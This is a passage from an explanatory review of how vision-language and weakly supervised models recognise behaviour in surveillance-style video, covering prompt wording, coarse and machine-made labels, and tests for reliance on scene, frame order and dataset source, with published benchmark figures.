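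Longer descriptions sometimes improve accuracy. Ali and colleagues compared plain labels with descriptions written by a language model. On ten actions from NTU RGB+D, the descriptions raised ViFi-CLIP's accuracy from 33.4% to 42.9%. On Toyota Smarthome, which shows older people's daily activities at home, they lowered it from 19.6% to 18.9%.

For question-answering models, the most important choice seems to be whether the question names the behaviours. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite three-second clips from the ShanghaiTech campus dataset and asked whether they showed anomalous behaviour. With a general definition of "anomalous", recall was 4.5% and precision was 100%. Adding the dataset's list of behaviours to the same prompt raised recall to 53% and lowered precision to 81%.

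A model cannot tell that ShanghaiTech counts cycling as an anomaly unless the prompt says so. But listing the anomalous behaviours was not enough by itself, because a longer and more formal prompt that named the same behaviours had a recall of only 9%. A developer could not have predicted from the two texts that one would detect six times as many incidents as the other.

Another option is to add examples to the prompt, though this requires a few labelled images. Benschop and colleagues found that examples improved average accuracy on UCF-Crime but tended to increase false alarms. Averaging over many wordings is safer. Radford and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 80 sentence templates for each category of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and improved accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a single template.

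### Similar actions and rare emotions

The main objection to zero-shot recognition is that it works only for behaviours that look different from one another. Ali and colleagues tested CLIP and four models that extend it to video. On Penn Action, which has 15 sports and exercise actions, accuracy ranged from 63% to 90%. On the 31 household activities in Toyota Smarthome, it ranged from 10% to 20%. On 20 actions from NTU RGB+D 120, CLIP scored 5.1%, about what guessing would give.

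The averages hide large differences between actions. In Smarthome, CLIP correctly recognised all the clips of someone watching television and 96% of those of someone eating at a table. It recognised none of the clips of people using a laptop, reading a book or sitting down, and 0.3% of those of people drinking from a cup. It apparently gave the same few labels to almost every clip, and may have based them more on the room than on the person. Such a system would be of no use to a care home, particularly for detecting falls, which look similar to sitting down.

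Part of the problem is that vision-language models seem to make little use of frame order. When Agarwal and colleagues shuffled the frames of videos showing facial expressions, two specialist networks fine-tuned on labelled examples lost about 15% of their F1 score. The scores of the vision-language models hardly changed, and Qwen3-VL improved very slightly on one of the two datasets. A model that ignores order can recognise a gun or a fire, but it will struggle to distinguish a customer taking a phone out of a pocket from one putting it in.

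Models also tend to do worse on emotions whose names are rare. On videos of 11 emotions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.60 for happiness, 0.26 for disappointment and 0.09 for helplessness. Qwen2.5-VL scored zero for helplessness. Agarwal and colleagues found that the scores correlated with how often each emotion's name appears in books, at about 0.8 for both models. The models mislabelled rare emotions as common ones, such as disappointment as sadness, but hardly ever did the reverse. If the same holds for behaviour, a system will tend to use common labels, reporting "chain snatching" as "fight" or "walking". The correlation is based on only 11 words, and book frequency is a proxy for frequency in the training data, which the companies don't publish.

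In defence of foundation models, scarcity also hurts trained specialist networks, which did badly on rare emotions too. HiCMAE, for example, scored 0.04 for helplessness. On the dataset with seven emotions, Gemini scored 0.60 without having seen any examples from it, while the two specialists scored 0.56 and 0.57. Agarwal and colleagues write that vision-language models struggle to match specialists, which is true of most of the models they tested but not of Gemini. All these scores measure agreement with annotators, who were also judging feelings from faces.

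The models in these studies are also small or old. Ali and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, and most of the others have 4 to 9 billion weights. Yao and colleagues used Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.2 to write prompts, but had a cheaper and older model judge the clips. Larger models will very likely do better, and according to *Action100M*, training on more video helps with the actions that depend on movement. None of these tests shows how much better larger models do on real surveillance footage.

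### Test videos that the model may have seen

UCF-101, Kinetics and UCF-Crime all contain videos from YouTube, and foundation models are also trained on data from the web. If the training data included a test video along with its title, such as "shoplifter caught on camera", the model may be relying on a memorised example rather than recognising the behaviour. A good score would then be weak evidence that the model can recognise behaviour in camera footage that has never been online.

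Radford and colleagues checked whether CLIP's training data contained near-duplicates of its test images. They built a program to find the duplicates, set its threshold by inspecting the matches, and compared accuracy on each full test set with accuracy after the duplicates were removed. Across 35 datasets, the median share of duplicates was 2.2%, and removing them rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest effect was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs. In Kinetics-700, many of the supposed duplicates were black frames from transitions between scenes.

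This is good evidence that CLIP's scores did not come from memorisation. It is weaker evidence about later models, which train on whole videos, and on far more of them. A check for duplicate pictures would also miss text that describes a test video without including it. Outsiders cannot repeat the check for a model such as Gemini because they don't have its training data.

Researchers can test on newer videos, which are less likely to overlap with the training data. Lin and colleagues included MSAD for this reason. Their system's AUC on MSAD was 86.0%, slightly higher than on UCF-Crime and 1.3 points below the best trained method. If memorised videos had been responsible for the UCF-Crime result, one would expect a clearly lower AUC on MSAD. But MSAD may be an easier test, and too few trained methods have scores on both datasets to check this. Police recordings that have never left the department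 would be a better test because they could not be in the training data.

### No labels for the task, or no human labels at all

A "zero-shot" model uses no labelled examples from the target task, but it may have been trained on human labels from other datasets. The model that scored 82.2% on UCF-101 was first trained on labelled clips from Kinetics-400. Open-VCLIP, the starting point for *Robust Zero-Shot Generalization for Open-Vocabulary Action Recognition via Task Arithmetic* (2026), was also trained on Kinetics-400. Ali and colleagues note that Kinetics includes many of the actions in their test sets, which helps explain why ViFi-CLIP did better than plain CLIP. Many of the test actions are therefore "unseen" only in the sense that the clips come from a different dataset.

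Other tests properly separate the training actions from the test actions but take both from one dataset. *Novel Semantic Prompting for Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2026) follows a protocol that divides the categories of UCF-101 or HMDB-51 into seen and unseen ones. A model may learn from labelled clips of the seen categories and is tested on the unseen ones. This shows whether it can handle a new action, but not a new camera.

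The same caution applies to surveillance. *No Need For Real Anomaly* used no anomaly datasets, but it used various segmentation datasets, in which labels mark the outlines of objects. VERA, one of the methods Lin and colleagues list, doesn't change the model's weights but uses weak labels from the target dataset to find the best questions to ask. *The Evolution of Video Anomaly Detection* (2025), a survey, counts such methods as training-free even though they use the same kinds of annotation as trained ones. LAVAD and Lin and colleagues' system come closest to using no labels for the task, since they combine pretrained models without changing them. Even CLIP depends on captions written by people, although they wrote them for their own reasons and weren't paid.

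This distinction may not matter much to a developer on a budget, because Kinetics already exists and reusing it adds no labelling cost. It matters more for behaviours that no public dataset covers, because a good score on actions similar to those in Kinetics is a poor guide to how well a system will recognise handcuffing or chain snatching.

Developers still need some labels from the task itself to choose a prompt or an alert threshold. Yao and colleagues tested 78 combinations: 13 prompts, each with and without the list of behaviours, at three clip lengths. They could measure the recall of each combination, 53% in one case, only because ShanghaiTech comes with labels. A developer with 20 labelled incidents could rule out the worst prompts, but a prompt that detects 11 of the 20 and one that detects 9 could easily rank in the opposite order on the next 20.

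## Training with few, coarse or machine-made labels

Developers who find a text description too unreliable can still avoid labelling every second of footage by giving each video a single label, labelling a few hundred clips carefully, or having a model do the labelling. The table is a rough guide to when each option makes sense.

| Labels | How developers use them | Sensible when |
|---|---|---|
| None | Describe the behaviour in a prompt | The behaviour looks distinctive and a person reviews the results |
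| One per video | Train a network that has to find the incident itself | Records show which videos contain an incident, but not when |
| A few hundred clips | Train a small classifier on top of a pretrained model | Each behaviour has at least several dozen examples |
| Thousands of clips | Fine-tune the pretrained model | The footage looks very different from the model's original training data |
| Machine-made, with a human-checked sample | Count a behaviour, or train another model | The behaviour is common and the model did well on similar footage |
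| Every incident, with times | Train in the usual way | The exact start matters, or the cheaper options miss too much |

Testing still requires detailed labels. Sultani and colleagues trained on 810 incident videos without start or end times, but several annotators marked those times in each of the 140 incident videos used for testing.

### One label for a whole video

A police log might show that a camera recorded a fight between nine and ten one evening. That entry is a weak label for the hour of video, and nobody had to watch the video to produce it.

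Multiple-instance learning trains on labels that cover whole videos by treating each video as a bag of segments. A bag labelled abnormal contains at least one abnormal segment, and a bag labelled normal contains none. Sultani and colleagues cut every video into 32 equal segments, each about 7.5 seconds long in a four-minute video. An existing video network, C3D, converted each segment into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a small new network turned that list into a score between 0 and 1.

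Training compares an abnormal video with a normal one. If a is the highest score of any segment in the abnormal video and n is the highest score in the normal video, the error is

L = max(0, 1 − a + n)

With a = 0.7 and n = 0.4, the error is 1 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.7. Training lowers it by raising a and lowering n, and the error reaches zero only when a = 1 and n = 0. Two small extra terms favour scores that are low for most of the video and change gradually.

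The formula does not specify which segment contains the incident. Suppose a man walking past a shop at first gets the highest score in a burglary video. Normal videos also show people walking past shops, and as training lowers their scores, the man's score falls too, until the break-in has the highest score. This works only if the normal videos are varied enough to include most harmless behaviour. If nobody reported a fight, its video would count as normal, and training would lower the scores of fights.

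The method reached an AUC of 75.4% on UCF-Crime, compared with 65.5% for the better of two methods trained only on normal videos. An ordinary classifier trained to separate abnormal videos from normal ones scored 50.0%, no better than guessing. Sultani and colleagues explain that the incident takes up only a short part of most videos, so the features of the whole video contain little information about it.

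Some of the network's failures were easy to understand. It missed a burglar climbing through an office window at night, and it raised false alarms over insects flying in front of the camera and a crowd gathered to watch a relay race.

### What a vision-language model adds

C3D does not process text, so the 2018 method could not use the names of incidents. *VadCLIP* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) kept the weak labels but replaced C3D with CLIP, whose weights were left unchanged. One part of the system scores each frame as normal or abnormal. The other compares each frame with the names of the incidents, averages the highest similarities for each name, and is trained to give the correct name the highest average. Training this second part requires a label for the kind of incident in each video, which is a little more information than a yes or no.

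Later methods have scored higher on UCF-Crime, with and without CLIP. *Adaptive Multi-Granularity Temporal Modeling for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (Li and Xiao, 2026) used I3D, a video network pretrained on labelled Kinetics clips. The highest score here is π-VAD's, as listed in *Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection with Anomaly-Connected Components and Intention Reasoning* (2026).

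| Method | Pretrained network | AUC on UCF-Crime |
|---|---|---|
| Sultani and colleagues | C3D | 75.4% |
| The same method, rerun with CLIP | CLIP | 84.1% |
| Li and Xiao | I3D | 87.2% |
| VadCLIP | CLIP | 88.0% |
| π-VAD | I3D | 90.3% |

Replacing C3D with CLIP accounts for nearly nine of the almost 13 points by which VadCLIP beats the 2018 method. The rest of VadCLIP's design, including its use of words, added about four. On XD-Violence, removing the part that uses words lowered average precision from 84.5% to 80.5%.

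A vision-language model helps but isn't necessary. Li and Xiao's method uses no text and comes within a point of VadCLIP. Changes in training can matter as much. *Decoupled Sensitivity-Consistency Learning for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) trained two parts of a system separately instead of together and combined their scores, which raised the system's AUC from 86.2% to 89.4%.

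These scores also overstate how well the systems find the moment of an incident. Most of the ordinary frames in the test come from videos with no incident, often filmed somewhere else. When Wu and colleagues compared frames only within the incident videos, VadCLIP's AUC dropped to 70.2%. They also tested whether it could name each incident and mark its start and end. Its mean average precision, across all incident types and several overlap thresholds, was 6.7% on UCF-Crime and 24.7% on XD-Violence. Weak labels may therefore be enough to pick out videos for a person to review, but a developer who wants the system to cut out clips of fights will probably have to label when some of the fights happen.

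False alarms have become rarer. Sultani and colleagues reported a rate of 1.9% on normal videos, and Li and Xiao reported 0.54% of frames. If the lower rate held on street cameras running all day, the system would flag about eight minutes of ordinary footage per camera each day, or more than seven and a half hours across Mannheim's 59 cameras.

Mumcu, Jones and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?* that systems trained on weak labels learn a fixed set of incidents rather than what is normal in a particular place. For example, a fight is normal in a boxing ring but not in the audience. They tested several systems on StreetScene, which shows a single street and counts jaywalking and illegal parking as anomalies. VERA, which learns from weak labels, had an AUC of 86% on UCF-Crime but 0% on StreetScene. LAVAD, which has no training for the task, fell from 80% to 56%.

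VERA's score of 0% overstates its failure, because it labelled every frame normal, and a system that gives every frame the same score would usually get 50%. It still detected no anomalies, even though its training had included the anomalous videos from the test. Two methods that learned from ordinary footage of the same street reached 67%, which is still not good. For local rules like these, collecting ordinary footage from the camera in question makes more sense than adding weak labels from elsewhere.

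### A small classifier on a frozen model

Suppose that a developer has labelled 400 clips. That is too few to train a large network from random weights, but it can be enough to train a small classifier on the output of a large network that somebody else has trained. The large network is frozen, which means that its weights don't change. The developer runs each clip through it once, stores the embedding z, and trains only the classifier. The simplest kind computes a score for each label k,

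score(k) = wₖ · z + bₖ

and converts the scores into probabilities. If z has 512 numbers and there are four labels, the classifier has 4 × 512 + 4 = 2,052 weights to learn, and a laptop can train it in seconds.

Srbinovska and colleagues did this with the police videos from Rochester. They took five or ten frames from each ten-second window, embedded them with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and combined the embeddings into one. They trained one classifier to label the setting as outdoors, indoors, inside a patrol car or unclear. Its best accuracy was 78.75%. Always answering "outdoors" would have been right for about 48% of the labelled windows, so the classifier gained about 31 percentage points over that baseline with only 428 labels. A larger version of OpenCLIP did slightly worse, at 75%, but both percentages are consistent with a test set of 80 windows, in which case the difference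 is only three windows.

Their second classifier, for the level of activity, never detected a foot pursuit. Each of the four settings had at least 68 labelled windows, but only 24 windows showed a pursuit, and some of these may have been in the test set. Scarcity is probably only part of the explanation, since embeddings of separate frames carry little information about movement. Adding motion measurements raised the best F1 score, averaged equally over the activity labels, from 0.42 to 0.45, but the pursuits remained undetected.

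Developers can also improve the frozen model without labels. Mueller, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *PriVi*, did this to recognise the behaviour of apes and monkeys, for which labelled video is scarce but unlabelled video is not. They started from V-JEPA, a model that had already been trained to predict the embeddings of hidden parts of a video from the visible parts, mostly on videos of people. They continued this training on 424 hours of primate video, 174 from research projects and 250 from YouTube. This took 11 hours on four graphics processors. They then froze the model's 304 million weights and trained a classifier with 220,000 weights.

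On PanAf500, a collection of camera-trap videos of chimpanzees and gorillas, the primate videos raised test accuracy from 83.0% to 86.7%. Mueller and colleagues also measured how accuracy depends on the number of labels:

- On PanAf500, cutting the labelled training videos from 400 to about 40 lowered accuracy by only 4.4%. The system still did better than X3D, an older network, with all 400.
- On ChimpACT, which shows chimpanzees in Leipzig zoo and has only 127 labelled training videos, accuracy fell more steeply. With a quarter of them, the system still beat X3D trained on all of them.

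This is the best evidence here that a good frozen model can replace most of the labels, but it probably overstates the method's accuracy somewhat. The comparison used the same validation videos that the team used to decide when to stop training. On PanAf500, accuracy averaged equally over the behaviours was 80% on the validation videos and 63% on the test videos. Rare behaviours count for more in that average, so a developer looking for rare behaviour should expect accuracy closer to 63%. The system was also given the correct box around each animal, which a real camera doesn't supply.

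Choosing the unlabelled videos took a modest amount of labelling. One annotator marked 2,500 images as relevant or irrelevant, and a classifier trained on these labels removed YouTube footage such as interviews with researchers. The filtered videos gave an accuracy of 89.2% on the PanAf500 validation set, compared with 86.1% for randomly chosen videos. A police force or transport operator with years of unlabelled recordings could try the same approach if it is allowed to train on them.

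### Learned prompts and fine-tuning

A developer with some labels can use them to train a prompt instead of writing one by hand. A learned prompt keeps the name of the behaviour but replaces the words around it with lists of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. VadCLIP uses 20 such lists, which gave an average precision of 84.5% on XD-Violence, compared with 81.1% for a handwritten prompt. However, nobody can read a learned prompt to check what it describes.

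Fine-tuning changes some or all of the model's own weights. It can teach the model details that its embeddings leave out, which no classifier on top of them could recover. But with few labels, it can make the model lose useful knowledge or memorise the training clips. In *Reducing annotation burden in physical activity research using vision language models*, Schönfeldt, Maylor and colleagues got better results from adjusting only the last layer of their networks than from adjusting every layer. Results were particularly poor when they changed all the weights of CLIP's image network in large steps.

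The primate results don't show whether freezing is better in general. On ChimpBehave, another zoo dataset, the frozen model's accuracy was 95.6% and the fully fine-tuned VideoMAEv2's was 92.3%. But when every behaviour counted equally, VideoMAEv2 scored higher, at 74.8% against 71.3%. The two models were also pretrained on different videos, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. It seems sensible to try a frozen model first, because it takes less compute to train, and to fine-tune only if the errors remain after adding more labels.

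### Letting a model label the images

A model can also produce the labels. Schönfeldt and colleagues tested this carefully, though for health research rather than surveillance. Researchers who validate activity trackers ask volunteers to wear a camera on the chest, and annotators then record what the person was doing from the pictures. The pictures are sensitive, so only trained staff can see them, which makes the labels expensive.

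The team used pictures from 161 people in Oxfordshire and 111 in Sichuan, China. The cameras took a picture about every 24 seconds in Oxfordshire and every 84 seconds in Sichuan. There were three labels: sedentary, light activity, and moderate-to-vigorous activity. The team compared two groups of models:

- CLIP, BLIP2 and LLaVA, three vision-language models that received no training on the task. LLaVA has 7 billion weights and BLIP2 has 3 billion.
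- A ResNet-50, which is an older image network, and CLIP's image network, both fine-tuned on pictures from 70% of the Oxfordshire participants.

The study used another 15% of the Oxfordshire participants for validation, to choose the best model and settings, and the last 15% for testing. It used the Sichuan pictures only for testing. Across 17 prompts and other settings, the vision-language models' agreement with annotators on the validation pictures ranged from a kappa of 0 to about 0.5. The best prompt, for LLaVA, listed a few activities and then asked, "Based on the objects in the image, what is the person likely doing?"

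The table shows the best model from each group. All figures except accuracy are medians over the participants.

| | LLaVA, not fine-tuned | CLIP's image network, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| F1, sedentary, Oxfordshire | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| F1, light activity, Oxfordshire | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| F1, moderate-to-vigorous activity, Oxfordshire | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy, Oxfordshire | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| Kappa, Oxfordshire | 0.54 | 0.67 |
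| Kappa, darkest 5% of Oxfordshire pictures | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Kappa, Sichuan | 0.26 | 0.19 |

The annotators had an advantage because they could look through a person's whole day, while the models received one picture at a time. For a fairer comparison, one member of the team labelled more than 500 random pictures from each study without any context. That person's kappa against the original labels was 0.63 in Oxfordshire and 0.57 in Sichuan. In Oxfordshire, the fine-tuned network was about as good as a person under the same conditions. In Sichuan, the person did nearly as well as in Oxfordshire but the models did far worse, so the pictures must have contained information that the models did not use.

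The fine-tuned network's performance dropped more in Sichuan than LLaVA's did and ended up lower. Labels from one place can evidently improve a model there without improving it elsewhere. A network that used three consecutive pictures did slightly better in Sichuan, with a kappa of 0.31, but was still well short of the human result.

The scores also leave out the hardest pictures. The team excluded pictures that annotators could not usably label, often because they were dark, blurred or obstructed. These made up about a quarter of the pictures in Oxfordshire and two thirds in Sichuan.

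Schönfeldt and colleagues recommend the models for labelling sedentary behaviour in people similar to those they were tested on. This is useful because people sit for most of the day. The result is less encouraging for surveillance, which needs to find uncommon behaviours. Even at 81% accuracy, annotators can't skip 81% of the work, because they don't know in advance which labels are wrong. LLaVA and BLIP2 are old, and newer models would very likely do better, but a developer would still have to measure the improvement on the footage to be labelled.

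### Labels with and without an independent check

*BehaviorVLM* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) used much newer models to label videos of mice, and its two experiments show how important it is to have a way to catch errors. In the first, six cameras filmed a mouse with fluorescent markers at 12 points on its body. The model, Qwen3.5-27B, had to match each glowing dot to a body part, such as the left ear or the base of the tail. People labelled only three frames by hand, and after that the model used its own recent answers as examples.

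The six cameras make it possible to test these answers. If the model has identified the same ear in every view, the six lines of sight meet at one point in space, so if they don't, at least one answer is wrong. Correcting answers this way reduced the average error from 9.2 to 6.6 millimetres. The same test can pick out doubtful labels for a person to check.

The second experiment was closer to behaviour recognition. A program divided videos of three mice into clips of roughly one to five seconds, a vision-language model described each clip, and a language model merged the descriptions into a timeline with labels such as "chase" and "feeding". The videos came with human labels, but Ke and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the machine's labels. In an example they present, the timelines for two of the mice contradict each other between about second 17 and second 19, with each showing the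 other mouse as the follower. In a video of people, the same error would confuse the person chasing with the person running away. The procedure has no equivalent of the six lines of sight, so it doesn't catch the error.

### Correcting a machine's count with a human sample

Where there is no physical check, people can label a random sample of the clips rather than all of them, even when the machine makes many mistakes.

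As a hypothetical example with invented numbers, suppose a machine labels a million clips from a station and marks 8% of them as showing someone running. Annotators then label 1,000 clips chosen at random from the million.

| | Annotators: running | Annotators: not running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine: running | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Machine: not running | 5 | 915 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

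In the sample, the machine marks 8% and the annotators mark 5%, so the machine's rate is three percentage points too high. The corrected rate for all the clips is

machine's rate on all clips + (annotators' rate − machine's rate, both in the sample) = 8% + (5% − 8%) = 5%

Here the corrected rate is the same as the annotators' own rate, but the machine's labels help when the sample is unrepresentative by chance. If the sample happened to contain more running than usual, and the machine marked 9% of it as running and the annotators 6%, the corrected rate would still be 8% + (6% − 9%) = 5%.

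Machine labels are more useful the less often they differ from the annotators' labels. With the 40 disagreements in the table, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the annotators' sample alone, which is hardly worth the extra work. With only ten disagreements, five in each direction, the margin would shrink to 0.6 points, and annotators working alone would need to label about 4,750 clips to match it.

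The sample has to come from all the clips, including those the machine didn't mark. Checking only the 80 marked clips would reveal the 35 false alarms but none of the five misses. The sample also has to come from the footage being studied, since a correction measured in Oxfordshire would be wrong for Sichuan. The annotators should label the clips before they see the machine's labels, because a suggested label can anchor their judgement.

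A simple random sample is of little use for very rare behaviour. If one clip in 10,000 shows a fight, 1,000 random clips will probably contain none. Developers can check a larger share of the clips with high scores and give each one less weight in the calculation, but fights with low scores will still be hard to find.

### When the trained model inherits the errors

Even after the count is corrected, the million clips still include about 35,000 that the machine wrongly labelled as running, and nobody knows which ones. A new model trained on these labels learns the same mistakes.

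Random mistakes do limited harm, but systematic ones are worse because the new model can learn their pattern. For example, if most of the 35 false alarms in the sample show people hurrying with a suitcase, the new model learns to label that as running. If the developer then tests it on clips that the first machine has labelled, this mistake will count as correct.

In the extreme case, the new model copies the first machine exactly. Its precision and recall are then both 100% against the machine's labels, but against the annotators' labels its precision is 56% (45 of 80) and its recall is 90% (45 of 50). More machine-labelled test data would not reveal this difference, but the 1,000 human-checked clips would, provided that the developer keeps them out of the training data.

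Using a second model to check labels is cheaper, but it works only if the two models make different mistakes, and models that share components may not. In the Oxford study, LLaVA and the best fine-tuned network both processed pictures with an image network from CLIP. If CLIP's embeddings fail to distinguish two activities, both models are likely to confuse them, and their agreement would look like evidence that the label is correct.

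## Checking whether the model relies on scene, camera or country

Even when every label is correct, a network can learn to predict labels from the wrong part of the picture, because training reinforces any pattern that lowers the error. If every golf swing in a dataset takes place on a golf course, the network can learn to recognise the grass instead of the swing. It may then label someone walking across the course as swinging a club, an example from *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations in the Background*.

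A network that relies on the scene can still score very well. Suppose a dataset has 500 clips of fights and 500 ordinary clips, and 450 of the fights but only 50 of the ordinary clips show a street at night. A network that labels every night street as a fight and everything else as ordinary labels 900 of the 1,000 clips correctly (90%). On a real street camera, it would raise alerts all night, whether or not anyone was fighting.

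### Why more clips from the same sources don't help

If the developer collects 10,000 more clips from the same websites, the night-street rule will still be right 90% of the time. *RESOUND* (Li, Li and Vasconcelos, 2018) compares this to a researcher whose only coins land heads 30% of the time. More tosses give the researcher a more precise estimate of a figure that is wrong for most coins.

Li and colleagues measured how far irrelevant cues can take a network. They used image networks that had learned to recognise objects, places or attributes of people in photographs, froze them, and trained a simple classifier on their output to name actions. The bias of a dataset towards one kind of cue is

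B = ln(accuracy using only that cue / accuracy of guessing)

B is zero for a dataset in which the cue is useless. *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (Choi, Gao and colleagues, 2019) reports that the place network's features gave an accuracy of 59.7% on UCF-101, compared with 1% for guessing, so B is 4.09. Objects were even more informative. "Playing piano" is the only action in UCF-101 with a piano in it, so a piano detector is enough to recognise it.

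The other accuracies in this table follow from the published values of B.

| Dataset | Actions | Guessing | Place features only | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTH, an early dataset with controlled filming | 6 | 17% | 67% | 1.39 |
| UCF-101 | 101 | 1% | 60% | 4.09 |
| Kinetics-400 | 400 | 0.25% | 13% | 3.96 |
| Diving48 | 48 | 2% | 7% | 1.26 |

Li and colleagues point out that Kinetics, the largest dataset they examined, is also the most biased overall. This doesn't show that large datasets are worse, because B can rise higher when there are more actions. Even perfect accuracy on KTH would give a B of only 1.79. The argument about the coins doesn't depend on this comparison.

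Li and colleagues built Diving48 to remove scene cues. Its 18,404 clips show 48 kinds of competitive dive, all with much the same board, pool and spectators, so a network has to follow the somersaults and twists to tell the dives apart. TSN, a network that had reached 85.1% accuracy on UCF-101 using three frames per video, reached 16.8% on Diving48.

### Hiding the person

The first check is to remove the people from the test clips. If a network still classifies the action correctly, it must be using something other than the movement. Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) masked everyone in the Kinetics videos and retrained a network on the masked videos. In some of their examples, such as parasailing and driving a tractor, a human viewer can also tell the action from the surroundings.

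*Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation* (Chung, Wu and Russakovsky, 2022) tested 74 existing networks trained on Kinetics. Software cut the people out of the validation clips and filled the holes with plausible background. The networks kept about 70% of their original accuracy. SlowFast, one of the better ones, fell only from 78.1% to 56.1%. With the person left in and the background replaced by plain grey, accuracy was around 20%.

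The two results aren't quite comparable, because a figure on a grey background is unlike anything in the training data. The software also treats objects as background, so a coffee mug stays in the picture when the person drinking from it is removed. The 70% therefore measures reliance on everything except the body, including objects as well as the place.

Benschop and colleagues tried a milder change on fight videos, replacing every person's whole body in RWF-2000 with a computer-generated one. The accuracy of the four vision-language models they tested fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, to between 71% and 82%. They attribute the drop to inconsistencies in the altered video. The new bodies still fight, so the test can't show how much the models rely on the setting. A developer of a fight detector could test this by removing the people altogether and counting how many clips the detector still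 labels as fights.

### Swapping the background

The second check uses clips in which the person's action conflicts with the background. Chung and colleagues pasted people from one Kinetics action onto the background of another, after removing the people originally there. One such clip might show someone doing a backbend on a snowmobile trail. On average, the 74 networks they tested predicted the person's action in 16.8% of these clips and the background's action in 29.5%.

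Flaws in the pasting explain little of the drop in accuracy. SlowFast was right 69.6% of the time when the new background came from a different video of the same action, but only 18.2% of the time when it came from a video of a random other action.

Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, repeated the test with vision-language models. Each model chose from five answers: the person's action, the action associated with the background, and three unrelated actions.

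| Model | Chose the person's action | Chose the background's action |
|---|---|---|
| SlowOnly, trained on Kinetics | 35.8% | 55.4% |
| CLIP | 29.3% | 53.7% |
| SigLIP2 | 25.5% | 58.9% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion weights | 40.3% | 48.8% |
| InternVL3, 78 billion weights | 45.7% | 48.4% |

The effect depends on how distinctive the place is. When choosing from all 400 Kinetics actions, CLIP labelled 89% of the people in front of a weather map as presenting the forecast, whatever they were doing. It never wrongly labelled people in front of backgrounds from clarinet videos as playing the clarinet, because people play the clarinet in many different places. A jeweller's counter might affect a theft detector in the same way the weather map affected CLIP.

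Pasted clips look odd, so a test on real video is useful. *MoHallBench* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) tested ten open vision-language models by asking whether a video showed an action that usually goes with the object or room in view but did not take place. On questions about objects, InternVL3 8B was correct 83.6% of the time when the action took place and 38.7% when it did not. When the action was absent, Qwen3-VL 8B was correct about 57% of the time for actions people seldom perform with the object, but only 23% for those they perform most often. Guessing would give 50%. A shop's system with this weakness could report that a customer had put a bottle in a bag because both were in view.

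### Showing one frame

If a network does as well with one frame as with the whole clip, either the test doesn't require movement or the network doesn't use it. The developer can repeat the frame to keep the input at its usual length. Some actions can legitimately be recognised from one frame, such as a person lying on the floor. But a raised arm in a single frame could be part of a wave or a punch, and *ActionAtlas* (2024), a test of specialised actions, includes sports moves that can be distinguished only over several frames.

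More frames seem to help where the movement matters. On Diving48, Li and colleagues raised C3D's accuracy from 11.5% to 27.6% by giving it 64 frames instead of 8. With more frames of the swapped videos, InternVL3 also chose the person's action more often and the background's less often. Training with more frames had a much smaller effect in Chung and colleagues' tests. TSN networks trained with three frames kept 69.4% of their accuracy on videos with the people removed, and those trained with eight kept 67.9%.

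### Reversing or shuffling the frames

Shuffling a video's frames changes only their order, so a network whose answers stay the same is ignoring the order. Most of the vision-language models ignored it when researchers shuffled videos of facial expressions. *Only Time Can Tell* (2021) tests networks on actions that people could no longer recognise once the videos were shuffled. This selection matters because a developer learns nothing by shuffling clips of an action that anybody could recognise from one frame.

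Reversing a clip is a stricter test for pairs of opposite actions, such as taking a bottle from a shelf and putting it back. A theft detector that gives a clip the same score played forwards and backwards is of little use. Reversal is a poor test for waving, which looks much the same in both directions.

Recent models still perform poorly on questions about the order of actions. *Beyond Scene Shortcuts* (Zhu, Huang and Zhao, 2026) reports results on MotionBench, a set of questions about movement in video. GPT-5-chat correctly answered 61.4% of the questions about which movement took place and 49.4% of those about the order of actions. Qwen3-VL 30B scored 61.0% and 45.1%.

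A related check is to cut off the end of a video and see whether the model still reports it. In *MoHallBench*, Chen and colleagues shortened videos of dives and asked Qwen3-VL 8B whether they showed the diver entering the water. With only the first 10% of the dive, it was right 80% of the time. With the first half, in which the diver had left the board but not reached the water, it was right 6% of the time. When ten models described shortened videos of dives, jumps and throws in their own words, nine invented the missing ending in 36% to 67% of cases. The tenth, Tarsier2, did so in only 6%, so this failure isn't inevitable. A police system with this fault could report a punch when the video shows only a raised fist.

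Other tests add misleading context instead of removing evidence. According to *Distorted or Fabricated?* (2026), a survey of errors in video models, NOAH inserts contradictory clips into about 9,000 videos to test whether models ignore the clips and instead describe what would fit the surrounding scene. RoadSocial tests whether footage of a road leads models to report collisions that never happened.

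### Training on one dataset and testing on another

The last check changes everything at once. The developer trains on one dataset, tests on held-out clips from it, then tests on a second dataset with the same behaviours. The relative drop is

(accuracy at home − accuracy elsewhere) / accuracy at home

A hypothetical system with 90% accuracy on its own dataset and 60% on another has a relative drop of a third (30/90). The drop alone doesn't show whether the cause is the place, the camera, the country or a different definition of the behaviour. The definitions need checking first, because a network trained to report any scuffle will do badly on a dataset that labels only injuries.

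Scores often drop by more than a third when a model is tested on data from a different source. The fall detectors trained on Le2i and UP-Fall lost 41% and 77% of their F1 scores on real accidents. In anomaly detection, VERA found no anomalies when researchers moved it from UCF-Crime to StreetScene. LAVAD, which had not been trained on either dataset, lost 24 of the 30 AUC points it had scored above chance. StreetScene defines anomalies differently, which accounts for part of both drops.

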